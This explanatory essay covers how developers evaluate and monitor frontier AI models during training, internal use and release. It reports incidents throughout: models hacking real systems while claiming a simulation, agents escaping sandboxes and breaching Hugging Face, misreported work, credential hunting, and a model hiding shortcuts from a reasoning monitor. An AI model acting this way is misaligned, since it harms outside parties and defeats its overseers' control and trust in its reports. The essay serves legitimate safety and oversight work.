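In July, Anthropic thought these incidents were closer to operational failures, because Claude often wrote that the internet was simulated. By September, it had concluded that it should not have relied so heavily on what the models wrote. It now attributes the incidents to two faults in the models. One is biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it continue. The other is recklessness, a willingness to cause harm to complete a task.

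The best evidence for this comes from experiments in which Anthropic restarted Mythos 5 partway through its transcript and changed what it saw. Clearer signs that the environment was real led the model to acknowledge that it might do harm but hardly changed its actions, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic also showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the same computer output without the rest of the transcript, and they were much more likely to identify the system as real. The model was evidently able to notice this, so a lack of ability is not a good explanation for its mistake.

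The internal research model stopped its attack in the original run, but it usually continued when Anthropic reran it from earlier points in the transcript, so the original stop offers limited reassurance.

Anthropic considers the incidents serious but not a new kind of misalignment. The models worked alone, kept to the exercises they had been given and did not try to hide what they had done. METR has agreed to investigate independently, initially for eight weeks.

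### Judging a test before running it

All of these tests were part of the companies' safety work, yet they caused the harm. A developer therefore needs to judge whether a dangerous-capability test is safe before running it.

A simple attempt to open a public web page from inside the environment built by Anthropic's partner would probably have revealed the configuration error. Anthropic now sets requirements that outside partners must meet before they run unreleased models without cyber safeguards.

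The developer also has to decide which safeguards to remove for testing. A classifier that blocks hacking would ruin a test of hacking ability, but there is little reason to turn off a monitor that only observes, since it does not change what the model can do. OpenAI estimates that its current monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. In a later experiment, adding the standing instructions and software from ChatGPT made the models over 100 times less likely to compromise systems outside the test. OpenAI has not said how much these additions would lower the models' scores. If the effect is small, the developer could use them in most tests.

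The tasks need checking too. No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with each other. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one. Evaluators may want to keep some unsolved tasks, since these could reveal a new ability, but they can give the model a way to report that it is stuck. They can also specify which systems the model may attack. None of the instructions in Anthropic's four cases included this information.

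Evaluators can check the isolation, the monitors and the tasks without running the new model, so they don't need an endless series of tests, each preceded by another. They can then give the model easy tasks with few tools and look at how it behaves before they ask it to attack anything.

### Use inside the company

Internal deployment exposes a model to harder conditions than most tests do. Employees give it real code, let it work for hours and may let it use their credentials. METR objects that the public bears the risks without knowing the model exists. Anthropic's staff began using Mythos Preview on February 24, more than a month before the company gave it to selected outside organisations.

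Anthropic had previously let staff use a new version as soon as tests during training looked satisfactory. For Mythos Preview, it added a 24-hour review before wider internal use, during which only a small group could use the model as an agent. Specialists in alignment, interpretability and security ran about a dozen sets of tests. They replayed a week of real requests from staff, checked whether the model was deliberately underperforming, and tried to get it to steal its own weights, which it refused to do even under pressure. They found that it was better than its predecessor at completing secret side tasks without alerting a monitor, and that it sometimes reported steps it had not carried out. Research leaders read the team's recommendation and approved internal use.

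The review missed the most worrying behaviour, which appeared only after staff began using the model under monitoring. Anthropic counted a few dozen significant incidents, nearly all involving earlier versions of the model. When a version lacked access to something it needed, it sometimes searched for other credentials. In very rare cases, a version put confidential information on web pages that outsiders could open.

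A short review is bad at finding rare behaviour. If a model does something dangerous once in 20,000 responses, evaluators who read 2,000 responses have about a 10% chance of seeing it, while staff who generate a million will encounter it about 50 times. Anthropic also found that its automated tests could not convincingly imitate very long tasks, and that restricting access to a small group reduced the variety of work it could observe. It still thinks the review was worthwhile and plans to repeat it, with more tests inside the tools that staff use. This seems right, because catching a model that would steal its own weights is worth a day's delay.

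METR's minimum standard is to test for dangerous capabilities before *widespread* internal use. A rule tied to widespread use or to release might never have applied to the OpenAI research model that attacked Hugging Face, because only a small number of staff used it and OpenAI did not intend to release it. It would be better to require an evaluation before anyone gives a model powerful tools on a network that contains something valuable. OpenAI now plans to evaluate alignment throughout a model's life, including models it uses only internally or to train other models.

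Outsiders have begun to examine internal use as well. In *Landmark new METR report*, Wiblin describes a tester who spent three weeks inside Anthropic imagining they were an evil Claude and looking for ways to launch an unauthorised copy. The exercise tests the company's defences, so it can remain useful for the next model.

### Fourteen days before capabilities research

A new model's faults can also spread to its successor if staff use the new model to help build it. In November 2026, Anthropic said it would experiment with waiting 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using that model for research into more capable ones.

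The commitment, which Häggström (2026) quotes in full in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, applies only to capabilities research. Staff may still use the model immediately for other work, and the commitment does not require the model to pass any test before the 14 days are up.

Amodei presents the wait mainly as a first step towards limiting how fast AI can improve AI, and wants the law to require a longer one. Lifland estimates that if Anthropic kept to 14 days throughout the period of rapid progress, full automation of AI research would arrive about two weeks later, and AI that could do nearly all white-collar work about four weeks later. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, put the delay to superintelligence at 37 days. The delays are modest because researchers can keep using the previous model,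 which is only slightly worse. Both sets of estimates come from the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress, so they are not independent.

Häggström considers the offer hopelessly inadequate. He had already compared Amodei's approach to a driver in thick fog near the Grand Canyon who ought to stop but only slows from 90 to 50 kilometres an hour, and he now thinks 85 would have been more accurate than 50.

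Fourteen days may be more valuable for evaluation than these estimates suggest. The wait is much longer than the 24-hour review, and staff who use the model for other work will produce the long, varied transcripts that the review lacked. If evaluators find a serious fault in those transcripts, it will not yet have spread through capabilities research. But the model can still get access to company systems through that other work, so the wait would not have prevented the incidents with Mythos Preview.

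### Stealing an unfinished model

A thief who copies a good checkpoint before the model is finished can do the post-training themselves, without training it to refuse harmful requests. The filters that the developer adds before release do not apply to the stolen copy, because they run on the developer's servers. METR concludes that testing before release does little to address theft, but acknowledges that keeping a model secret gives some protection, since thieves are less likely to look for a model they have not heard of.

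Testing checkpoints during training can still help by showing when the weights have become dangerous enough to need stronger protection, but only if the developer can provide that protection quickly.

Neither company has reported any theft of weights in the incidents described here. But OpenAI's agents gained administrator access to part of its research network, so the risk of theft may not come only from outsiders. OpenAI later moved the research model's checkpoints into restricted storage, removed the other available copies, and paused some of its training, among other measures.

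### Whether better containment would be enough

Someone who accepts all of this could still think developers should improve containment rather than evaluate models earlier, because a good sandbox protects against a model that nobody has assessed. Anthropic believes none of its four incidents would have happened if the tests had been isolated from the internet as intended.

Early evaluations also have a poor record so far. Anthropic's audits before release did not reveal that its models were capable of misbehaviour this serious, and its 24-hour review missed Mythos Preview's worst behaviour. A company with ten spare engineers might well prevent more harm by having them fix sandboxes than write more tests.

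The OpenAI incident is the best evidence against relying on containment alone. OpenAI had tested its sandbox, but the agents found flaws that nobody knew about. In other cases, a model is not isolated because it has been given access on purpose. Anthropic describes a separate test by the UK's AI Security Institute in which Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the live internet, which the testers had deliberately let it use. Models deployed internally also need access, since a model that could not reach any of the company's code would be of little use to its programmers.

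A developer also cannot treat containment and propensity as separate problems, because the same fault can make a model dangerous and hide it from a monitor. Anthropic tested whether its new monitors would have caught the incidents. The monitors that block actions as they happen reliably did, but those that review a model's reasoning afterwards would have missed the Mythos 5 case, because the model's claims to be in a simulation convinced the monitor as well.

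Evaluations can improve once developers know what to look for. Anthropic has built a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, and in it that model took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so about 30% of the time, but only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated. It is therefore hard to tell how they would behave on the real internet. Still, a developer that saw an 80% rate would have a strong reason to check the network connection before running a hacking test.

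At OpenAI, an evaluation of the training transcripts in June might have revealed the agents' growing tendency to probe systems and share data. It might also have missed it, since OpenAI found the pattern later, using monitors it had improved in hindsight. But its staff already had some of the evidence. In late May, a team saw an agent exchanging messages with others and reaching the internet without permission. On June 27, a security alert led responders to an ExploitGym run in which agents were doing much the same, and the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop it. Two weeks later, agents taking the same test were inside Hugging Face's servers.

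## Checks while training is under way

Once training has begun, a developer can test the model itself instead of relying on forecasts, and can still change its plans in response to the results. But a checkpoint is an unfinished model, and it may have been trained further by the time the results are ready. The developer therefore has to allow for the capabilities the model will gain before the next test.

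### Quick tests first

A training run produces too many checkpoints to test each one thoroughly. The Frontier Model Forum estimates that a set of mostly automated tests takes days. A fuller assessment of a model that may be close to a dangerous level takes from a few days to a couple of weeks, or longer if early findings are worrying. Some developers therefore run less intensive automated tests throughout training and reserve fuller assessments for checkpoints that have improved unusually fast.

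Evaluators can calculate perplexity with little compute, even for a base model that cannot yet follow instructions. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss. A perplexity of 6 means that the model is as uncertain about the next token as if it were choosing between six equally likely ones. If the loss on a collection of virology papers falls from 2.0 to 1.8 between two checkpoints, the perplexity falls from 7.4 to 6.0. This fall shows that the model is learning virology, but not that it could help someone make a virus.

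Evaluators can start with part of a standard benchmark and run the rest if the score is near a worrying level. On hard tasks, they can give credit for individual steps.

If fuller tests confirm a jump, the developer can strengthen its security for the rest of the run, limit access to the model, or add protections before staff start using it. A score far below expectations also needs investigating, because the test may be faulty or the model may be underperforming on purpose.

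Many developers decide in advance how large an improvement will trigger fuller tests, which makes it harder to dismiss an inconvenient result. The Forum notes that developers may choose to test too many models rather than too few, because missing a dangerous ability is worse than running an unnecessary test.

This approach still depends on someone guessing correctly which runs deserve attention. According to Pachocki's account in Constantin (2026), *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, OpenAI was not monitoring the model that broke into Hugging Face because it had underestimated the model's abilities. Developers also have to choose which abilities to test first. Misuse by people with few resources usually becomes a serious risk only after wide release, so the Forum thinks developers can address it later. But a model that acts on its own, deceives its testers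 or would be valuable to a sophisticated thief could be dangerous during training.

### Why a checkpoint can understate the finished model

Towards the end of pre-training, developers usually reduce how far each step moves the weights, and many also switch to their best data. The loss then tends to fall faster. A checkpoint from the middle of a long run is therefore usually worse than a model whose training was planned to end after the same amount of computation.

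A checkpoint may also have knowledge that it cannot yet use. A base model asked to find a flaw in a program may write more questions of the same kind, because such a text might continue that way. Evaluators can estimate a checkpoint's abilities better by briefly fine-tuning a copy to follow instructions and giving it tools. The estimate still won't include whatever abilities months of reinforcement learning will add.

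Some developers are trying to test one checkpoint thoroughly and then use automated measures to confirm that later training has changed the model very little. The Forum does not consider these techniques reliable yet, so developers make cautious estimates of how much the model could change.

Fine-tuning a copy of a model can also give an early indication of its propensities. In *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties*, Google DeepMind's interpretability team applied Gemini's usual supervised fine-tuning to a version that had only been pre-trained. They concluded that most of the properties relevant to safety seemed to come from these two stages, not from reinforcement learning. The team warned that this might not apply to other developers' models or to future versions of Gemini. Where it does apply, evaluators could learn most of what they need before reinforcement learning begins. OpenAI's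 agents probed off-limits systems more often as reinforcement learning went on, which is a reason to keep testing during that stage.

The trend across several checkpoints can be more informative than any one result. Suppose a model tries to get around a restriction in 1 of every 10,000 task attempts at the first checkpoint, 4 at the second and 16 at the third. These rates are all low, but if the rate keeps quadrupling, it will be above 2% two checkpoints later. Reinforcement learning makes such rates easier to measure because the run produces a huge number of task attempts.

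Developers also need to know why a rate is rising. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces a mathematical framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. A developer that finds a faulty grader is rewarding the behaviour can repair the grader. This is usually better than adding a penalty, which might only teach the model to hide the behaviour.

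### Testing at fixed intervals

A developer can also commit to full tests at fixed intervals, regardless of the quick tests' results. Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, required tests for dangerous abilities after every fourfold rise in effective compute, including in the middle of a run. Effective compute is training computation adjusted for improvements in algorithms and data. For example, if a run uses twice as much computation as the last one and a new method makes it twice as efficient, effective compute has risen fourfold. The policy also required tests every three months, to catch gains from better fine-tuning and tools.

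A fixed ratio leads to long gaps between tests late in a run. Suppose the last model the developer tested used one unit of effective compute, and the new run uses one unit a week for 16 weeks. The tests then come after weeks 4 and 16. In the 12 weeks between them, neither the fourfold rule nor the three-month rule requires a test.

The gap between checks is more reasonable than it looks, because the loss falls more slowly as a run goes on. Under the simple scaling law with α = 0.05, every fourfold rise in computation lowers the reducible loss by about 7%, whether it takes three weeks or three months. But a particular ability may improve abruptly during those three months, which is a good reason to run quick tests as well.

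Anthropic combined the two approaches in October 2024. The revised policy required a full assessment when automated tests in risky areas showed an improvement equivalent to a fourfold rise in effective compute, or when six months' worth of improvements in fine-tuning and other elicitation methods had accumulated. The second condition replaced a requirement to assess every three months.

The February 2026 revision introduced risk reports every three to six months and withdrew Anthropic's promise to pause. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI is slowing down its next model over 'critical' cyber risk*, Anthropic reasoned that the world becomes less safe if one lab stops while its rivals race ahead.

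A further version of Anthropic's policy took effect in July 2026. It includes a threshold for "dramatic acceleration", which Cotra (2026) describes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Anthropic reaches the threshold when its models' capabilities improve at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to AI research, and AI's contribution plausibly explains the increase. Anthropic has revised the policy at least twice in 2026, so anyone relying on a particular testing interval should check the version in force.

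If models start improving twice as fast, they will improve twice as much between tests held every three months. Spacing tests by effective compute partly corrects for this, because better algorithms bring the next test forward.

### How quickly a result goes out of date

METR measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues found in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that time horizons on METR's tasks, which mostly involve software, were doubling about every 3.6 months. The best public models had reached 27 hours.

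At that rate, the horizon after t months is 2^(t/3.6) times its starting length. Six weeks is about 1.4 months, so a developer should raise a six-week-old result by about 30%.

METR's estimate of the doubling time for the period since 2023 fell from about 165 days to 131 when it introduced a new set of tasks in January 2026, according to *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026). The newer estimate of 3.6 months is about 110 days. The table shows how much a time horizon would grow under the two more recent estimates.

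| Age of the result | Growth if the horizon doubles every 131 days | Growth if it doubles every 3.6 months |
|---|---|---|
| 2 weeks | 8% | 9% |
| 6 weeks | 25% | 30% |
| 3 months | 62% | 78% |
| 6 months | 163% | 217% |

Which estimate is right hardly matters for a result that is two weeks old, but it makes a large difference for one that is six months old. A developer that tests so rarely has to rely heavily on the trend.

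### Calculating a safety buffer

A safety buffer is the margin between a dangerous level and the test score at which the developer acts. It has to cover growth before the next result, and also any ability that the test failed to bring out. These are easiest to add when both are in doublings:

b = t/d + s

Here b is the buffer. The first term accounts for growth, where t is the longest time between one test and the developer's response to the next, and d is the doubling time. The second term, s, is the shortfall in elicitation, which is 1 if a skilled outsider could get twice the time horizon that the evaluators measured. The developer should act when the measured horizon reaches the dangerous level divided by 2^b.

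Suppose a developer decides it needs stronger safeguards before a model reaches a time horizon of 40 hours on hacking tasks. It tests every six weeks and needs two more weeks to run the tests and respond, so t is eight weeks. With a doubling time of 3.6 months, that is 0.51 doublings. The developer also thinks a skilled outsider could get 1.5 times the horizon it measures, which adds 0.58 doublings. The buffer is about 1.1 doublings, a factor of 2.1, so the developer should act when the measured horizon reaches about 19 hours.

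If the developer ignored elicitation, it would wait until the measured horizon was 28 hours. A model that scored 25 hours would pass, although a skilled outsider could already get 37.5 hours out of it and could get 40 about ten days later.

At METR's rate, 1.1 doublings take about four months, so the buffer requires the developer to have its safeguards ready about four months before its own tests would show a horizon of 40 hours. If the developer overestimates the shortfall, it will spend money and delay work unnecessarily.

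Anthropic's 2023 policy used a similar idea but measured the buffer in effective compute. It aimed for a sixfold buffer, larger than the fourfold interval between tests, so that training could safely continue while evaluators worked. Growth between tests could use up a factor of four, leaving a factor of 1.5 for everything else, including better elicitation. That would not be enough if better elicitation could improve a model as much as doubling its effective compute.

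The shortfall is the hardest part to estimate, because outsiders often find better prompts and tools soon after a model's release. The Frontier Model Forum suggests either leaving a margin for such improvements or treating results as valid for a limited time. For example, a developer could decide that a cybersecurity result expires after three months, even if nobody trains the model further.

### When one developer moves faster than the trend

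The growth term assumes that a developer's models improve at about the same rate as the general trend. METR's trend comes from public models, but the developer is testing an unreleased one and may have found a better training method that has not been used to train any public model.

METR estimates that Anthropic's progress has roughly doubled in speed, with a confidence interval of about 1.3 to 3 times, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Anthropic has told investors that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for dramatic acceleration, and Cotra thinks the company has already crossed it.

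If the developer in the example improved twice as fast as the trend, growth over eight weeks would be 1.02 doublings instead of 0.51, and the developer would need to act at about 13 hours instead of 19. This calculation tests the assumption and is not an estimate for Anthropic, because METR's general trend includes Anthropic's models and may already reflect some of the acceleration.

Calendar trends are even less suitable during pre-training. A model can go from untrained to matching the best public models in a few months, while the trend is based only on finished models. Developers should therefore base the growth term for pre-training on computation and on the improvement between recent checkpoints. METR's trend is more useful for judging how soon to retest a finished model or assess its successor, but a trend in software tasks may be a poor guide to how fast models improve at biology.

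### OpenAI's pause in August 2026

The Hugging Face incident and Astra's early test results led OpenAI to announce a pause on August 18. After those tests, OpenAI could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity. On August 7 it had begun requiring monitoring whenever Astra used tools, more than three weeks before it announced that the model had reached that level, and a safety buffer is meant to provide this kind of lead time.

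OpenAI first stopped running frontier models in its research clusters if they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. It then reviewed each type of work separately. For two weeks, it paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for deployment, and it held back its largest planned run for longer. Smaller training runs and evaluations continued under stricter controls, and OpenAI moved safety and alignment work to the more secure systems first. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the pause would delay later releases but that the company still expected to release its next model soon.

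Before resuming, OpenAI wanted better isolation, so that breaching one barrier would not give access to the internet or another internal network. It also extended monitoring to all reinforcement learning and evaluations with tools for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, and required stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training. OpenAI restarted the large run on August 28, once the new requirements were in place, but continued to hold back some smaller experimental runs.

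Neither of OpenAI's two announcements gives a test score or failure rate that the run had to meet. Some readers objected that outsiders could not tell whether OpenAI had finished strengthening its systems, and others suspected that a company could use a safety pause to explain away a disappointing run. The public evidence does not settle this. OpenAI could have answered much of the criticism by publishing the conditions for resuming before the work began and having an outsider confirm them.

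### The second pause

On September 20, an agent in a training run got around its network restrictions and reached a public chatbot on the internet. OpenAI reported that its monitoring raised an alert within 15 minutes and that staff stepped in three minutes later. In July, OpenAI had taken eleven days to notice that agents had escaped.

However, staff took about two and a half hours to end the run. Under the rules OpenAI announced in August, they were expected to pause an activity unless they could establish within 30 minutes that a highest-priority alert was false. If this alert had that priority, they took about five times as long. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that a kill switch failed, which may explain some of the delay. The more recent claim that OpenAI can halt a model within 35 seconds of an order therefore needs testing in real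 runs as well as drills.

Within a week, OpenAI had paused training and evaluation of its latest models, along with any other use that involved tools. KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* links the decision to other agents' unexpected activity on government websites. OpenAI considered the chatbot incident less serious than earlier ones and closed the gap with blocks in two independent layers of protection.

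A developer that stops evaluations learns less about its model. Stopping was still a reasonable precaution in September, because evaluations give agents tools and the July attack had started during an evaluation. OpenAI could have kept studying saved transcripts and testing models without tools while it repaired its defences.

### What monitoring costs

OpenAI's new monitoring system first uses activation classifiers, small detectors that read a model's internal activity at every token. If a classifier detects something suspicious, more powerful automated systems examine the model's actions, its available reasoning and the rest of its behavior. Like running quick tests first, this saves money because the expensive systems examine only a small part of the activity.

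OpenAI estimates that monitoring uses about 20% as much computation as the inference it monitors, though this varies a lot between tasks. Constantin's description of this as "a fifth of the machine" leaves out the computation a training run uses to update the weights. If generating the model's attempts takes 60% of a run's computation, monitoring all of them adds about 12% to the total.

On a 20-week run, 12% is about two and a half weeks of computing. That is only slightly more than the two weeks of reinforcement learning that OpenAI lost in its first pause, and monitoring could also have limited the harm to Hugging Face. Monitoring is easier to justify for a model with powerful tools than for one that only produces text.

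In October 2026, METR reported that outside testers had found gaps in the monitoring OpenAI was using in July.

### Admitting outside evaluators during training

On September 22, OpenAI said that it would let outside groups assess its models during training. *OpenAI will let outside groups test its models during training* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company was in talks with METR and Redwood Research, a group that studies how to keep untrustworthy AI under control. OpenAI had not named a partner or set terms of access. Ten days earlier, Altman had promised evaluators desks, badges, laptops and the right to publish what they found. OpenAI was less specific on September 22, when it said that evaluators might come to its offices for the most sensitive work. By early December, Apollo Research had announced a pilot with OpenAI.

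An outsider who sees only the finished model has to trust the developer's account of how it was trained. Someone with access during training could compare checkpoints, read the model's attempts at tasks, and check whether the developer had fixed a faulty task or only removed evidence of the problem. They could also see which results the developer decided to ignore. They would need to choose some of the checkpoints themselves, because a developer that chose them all could leave out the worst.

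Anthropic has named the consulting firm Accenture as its evaluator and will pay it at least $1 billion over five years. Accenture is also the largest corporate user of Anthropic's programming tool, Claude Code, so it has two commercial reasons to stay on good terms with Anthropic. Anthropic acknowledged this problem in its announcement and wrote that the money should come from pooled or government funds, which do not yet exist.

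Access also does not guarantee that the public will see the evidence. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR says it could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying the information could help other developers move faster. METR had the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether they affected its findings, so readers know what kind of evidence is missing but cannot check METR's reasoning for themselves.

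### How training can damage later evidence

Training can also make later checks less reliable. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a Google training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. The model could avoid the penalty by not taking shortcuts, or by taking them without mentioning them there.

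Open discussion of shortcuts fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), adds that signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions became 26% more common.

A rough calculation shows how misleading this could be. Suppose the number of shortcuts also rose by 26%, from 1,000 to 1,260. The model would have mentioned 888 of them at the start and about 801 at the end. A monitor that caught every mention would have recorded a fall of about 10%, and one that counted words associated with shortcuts would have recorded a fall of 61%. Meanwhile, unmentioned shortcuts would have risen from 112 to 459.

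Google also had a comparable run in which the grader could no longer see the reasoning. In that run, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the change. The size of the effect and how common it is are less certain, because the run was small and did not contribute to any model Google released.

OpenAI disclosed a similar mistake in May 2026. Its graders had seen the reasoning of several models during reinforcement learning. According to *OpenAI Just Admitted a Safety Process Went Wrong During Training*, an online summary, the company found no clear sign that those models had become harder to monitor. Accidentally grading a model's reasoning may do little damage in some cases, or the damage may have been too subtle for OpenAI's tests to detect.

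Google cites its result as a reason not to penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. Other tests can have the same problem. If a developer trains a model on the scenarios it uses to test for deception, a better score may show only that the model has learned those scenarios. Evaluators therefore need some tests that the training team never uses.

Even a test that is kept out of training can lose its value if a developer keeps producing new versions of a model until one passes. Suppose a test misses a certain fault in 10% of the models that have it. If a developer produces ten versions that all have the fault, and the results are independent, there is a 65% chance that at least one will pass. A developer that goes back to an earlier checkpoint after a failure should therefore look for the cause and change the training, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview. It should also record how many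 versions failed before one passed.

Some problems can be detected only after someone invents a new test. Cheng notes that Gemini 3.1 Pro is unusually good at controlling what it writes in its reasoning, but nobody knew this when it was released because there was no benchmark for it yet. A developer that stores its old checkpoints securely can run a new test on them to find out when in training the problem began.

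## Evaluating the model after post-training

After post-training, evaluators can test the model that people will use and no longer have to guess what months of further training will add. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, published on September 1, gives a detailed example of this kind of evaluation.

Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 have the same model weights. Anyone can use Fable 5.1, which has extra safeguards against misuse in biology and cybersecurity. Mythos 5.1 has looser safeguards in those fields, and Anthropic offers it only to vetted people and organisations. For some tests, Anthropic also used a "helpful-only" version with the safeguards against harmful requests removed.

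### Testing with and without safeguards

In March 2025, few companies tested their models both with and without safeguards. Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues argued in *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (2025) that companies should do both, because either result can mislead on its own.

A test without safeguards estimates the harm someone could do after stealing the weights or getting around every protection. If the model turns out to be dangerous, the company still doesn't know whether its refusals and filters would stop the public from using the dangerous ability. If the model turns out to be harmless, the company may not notice that its refusals don't work, which will matter as soon as it trains a more capable model.

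Testing a model with its safeguards in place estimates what a user could get out of the product. A model that refuses all dangerous requests may still have the knowledge to fulfil them, and someone who stole the model could remove the refusals by fine-tuning. Conversely, a model that agrees to help with a weapon may look alarming but give useless advice.

| Without safeguards | With safeguards | What the company can do |
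|---|---|---|
| No dangerous ability found | Refuses reliably | Release the model, probably even its weights |
| No dangerous ability found | Often complies | Probably release it, but improve the safeguards before the next model |
| Dangerous ability | Refuses reliably | Possibly offer it through the company's own servers, and guard the weights |
| Dangerous ability | Often complies | Strengthen the safeguards before any release |

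Bowen and his co-authors illustrated this with four models. They couldn't access versions without safeguards, so they estimated the models' dangerous knowledge from about 400 multiple-choice chemistry questions, which were innocuous enough that the models hardly ever refused. They then had GPT-4o rewrite the questions as open-ended requests and kept the 39 that a filter classified as unsafe.

| Model | Correct answers | Dangerous requests it complied with |
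|---|---|---|
| o1 | 70–75% | 10–15% |
| GPT-4o | 70–75% | 50% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 55% | 10–15% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45% | 10–15% |

An evaluator would have treated o1 like GPT-4o after measuring only knowledge, or like Gemini after measuring only refusals. If a company considers 60% too much dangerous knowledge, GPT-4o needs better safeguards before any release, while o1 might be safe on the company's servers as long as nobody steals it. If the limit is 80%, all four models might be fit for release, but GPT-4o's tendency to comply would be a warning about its successor.

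These figures are only illustrations. With 39 requests, the difference between 10% and 15% is two requests, but the gap between those rates and GPT-4o's 50% is much clearer. Answering multiple-choice questions about chemistry is also very different from making a weapon.

One objection is that a safety case needs only one sound argument, so if a model cannot do serious harm, it doesn't matter whether it refuses. Bowen and colleagues reply that a company also needs to plan for its next model. This is a good reply when releases are close together, as when Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 three weeks after Mythos 5.1. However, a helpful-only version is itself dangerous if it leaks, and a company may have to create one specially for testing.

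### Bringing out the model's full ability

Removing refusals is only the first step in elicitation. An evaluator who asks a model one question and records the answer will learn less about what it can do than a determined attacker, who can give the model tools, let it work for hours and try again when it fails.

Anthropic gave most participants in its biology tests a helpful-only version of the model with web search, research tools and extended thinking, in which the model reasons at length before answering. The setup can affect the results, as it did in an automated test where the model had to predict from a set of measurements how RNA sequences (chains of genetic code) would perform, then design better ones. The basic version of the test allowed up to two hours of tool use and a million tokens. The longer version allowed 24 hours and two million tokens, and included eight graded reports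 from an earlier model's attempts. Mythos 5.1 did better on every measure in the longer version, so evaluators who ran only the two-hour version would have underestimated it. Its predecessors had gained little or nothing from the longer version on one of those measures.

Even so, Anthropic's elicitation had weaknesses. The helpful-only version was an earlier snapshot of the model and still occasionally refused or underperformed on dangerous biology tasks. Anthropic suspects that it also made somewhat worse mistakes in scientific reasoning than the released model. If so, the experts who tried to plan attacks with it had a weaker assistant. Anthropic says this modestly reduces its confidence in the results.

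Evaluation results also depend on the tester's skill. When Anthropic had some of its own science fellows try to design a dangerous agent, they found that they needed their expertise to phrase questions in a way that produced useful answers, so a less skilled tester would have underestimated the model's capabilities. A safety buffer includes an elicitation term because an attacker with more patience or better methods might draw out more capability than the testers did.

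### Comparing the results with a threshold

Anthropic has two capability thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background make and use a known type of weapon with potentially catastrophic effects. It reaches CB-2 if it can replace the experts whose scarcity is now the main obstacle to developing new types.

Nobody can measure either directly, so Anthropic sets a benchmark for each test that it considers notable. The table compares some of these benchmarks with the results for Mythos 5.1.

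| Test | Notable result | Mythos 5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Two long virology tasks | Above 0.80 | 0.81 and 0.87 |
| Virology questions with images | 0.221, the experts' average | 0.58 |
| Designing DNA that evades commercial screening | All criteria met for 10 of 10 pathogens | 1 of 10 |
| Predicting how RNA sequences will perform | Better than 75% of 57 skilled people | Better than 90% |

Experts also tried to plan attacks with the model's help and rated its usefulness from 0 to 4. The biologists' median rating was 2, meaning the model gave specific information and saved an expert meaningful time. Two chemists thought it comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, while a third gave it 0. No expert has yet given any of Anthropic's models a 4, the level of a world-leading specialist.

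Anthropic treated Mythos 5.1 as having reached CB-1 but not CB-2. Its testers found that the model rarely produced new ideas, kept returning to the same design, and presented optimistic plans until someone challenged them. Some of its dose and yield figures were guesses, and anyone who knows enough to catch errors like these has less need of the model.

One exercise complicates this conclusion. Five teams, each pairing a biologist with someone skilled at using language models, had 16 hours to plan a defence against an imaginary engineered crop disease. The two teams whose biologists specialised in plant disease scored slightly higher overall, but the graders could not reliably tell their plans from the others, and the best non-specialist team beat one of them on every measure. The model seems to have largely made up for missing expertise, which matters because CB-2 is about replacing expertise.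 But five teams are too few to settle the matter, and the threshold refers to a handful of world-leading experts, not ordinary specialists.

Anthropic calls its RNA test "necessary but insufficient", meaning a model could pass it and still be unable to develop a weapon. A low score would therefore be reassuring, but a high score would not show whether the model could develop one. As models pass more of these tests, the decision depends increasingly on what experts think.

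Anthropic's threshold for AI research covers a model that could dramatically accelerate that research or replace all of the company's researchers and engineers at competitive cost. Recent models have beaten the best human results on many of Anthropic's automated tests of research skill, so the company didn't run those tests on Mythos 5.1. It relied mainly on employees who had used the model in their work. They found that it often stated guesses as facts and exaggerated how much it had finished. Anthropic also looked for a sustained, AI-driven doubling in the pace of its progress and did not find one.

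Mowshowitz (2026) calls such judgements "a function of vibes" in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, his review of the next model, Mythos 5.2, released in November. He agrees that it had not reached CB-2 but asks what score would have persuaded Anthropic that it had. Graders estimated that people without the model would need 15 working days to reproduce its users' biology reports, up from 8.4 days for Opus 5.5, but no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Anthropic could answer him by announcing before its next test what result would count as reaching the threshold, such as a feasibility score of 7 from any team.

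Mowshowitz disagreed with the company about AI research because METR had just estimated that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed. The estimate is uncertain and close to Anthropic's doubling threshold, so reasonable people could disagree about whether the threshold has been met.

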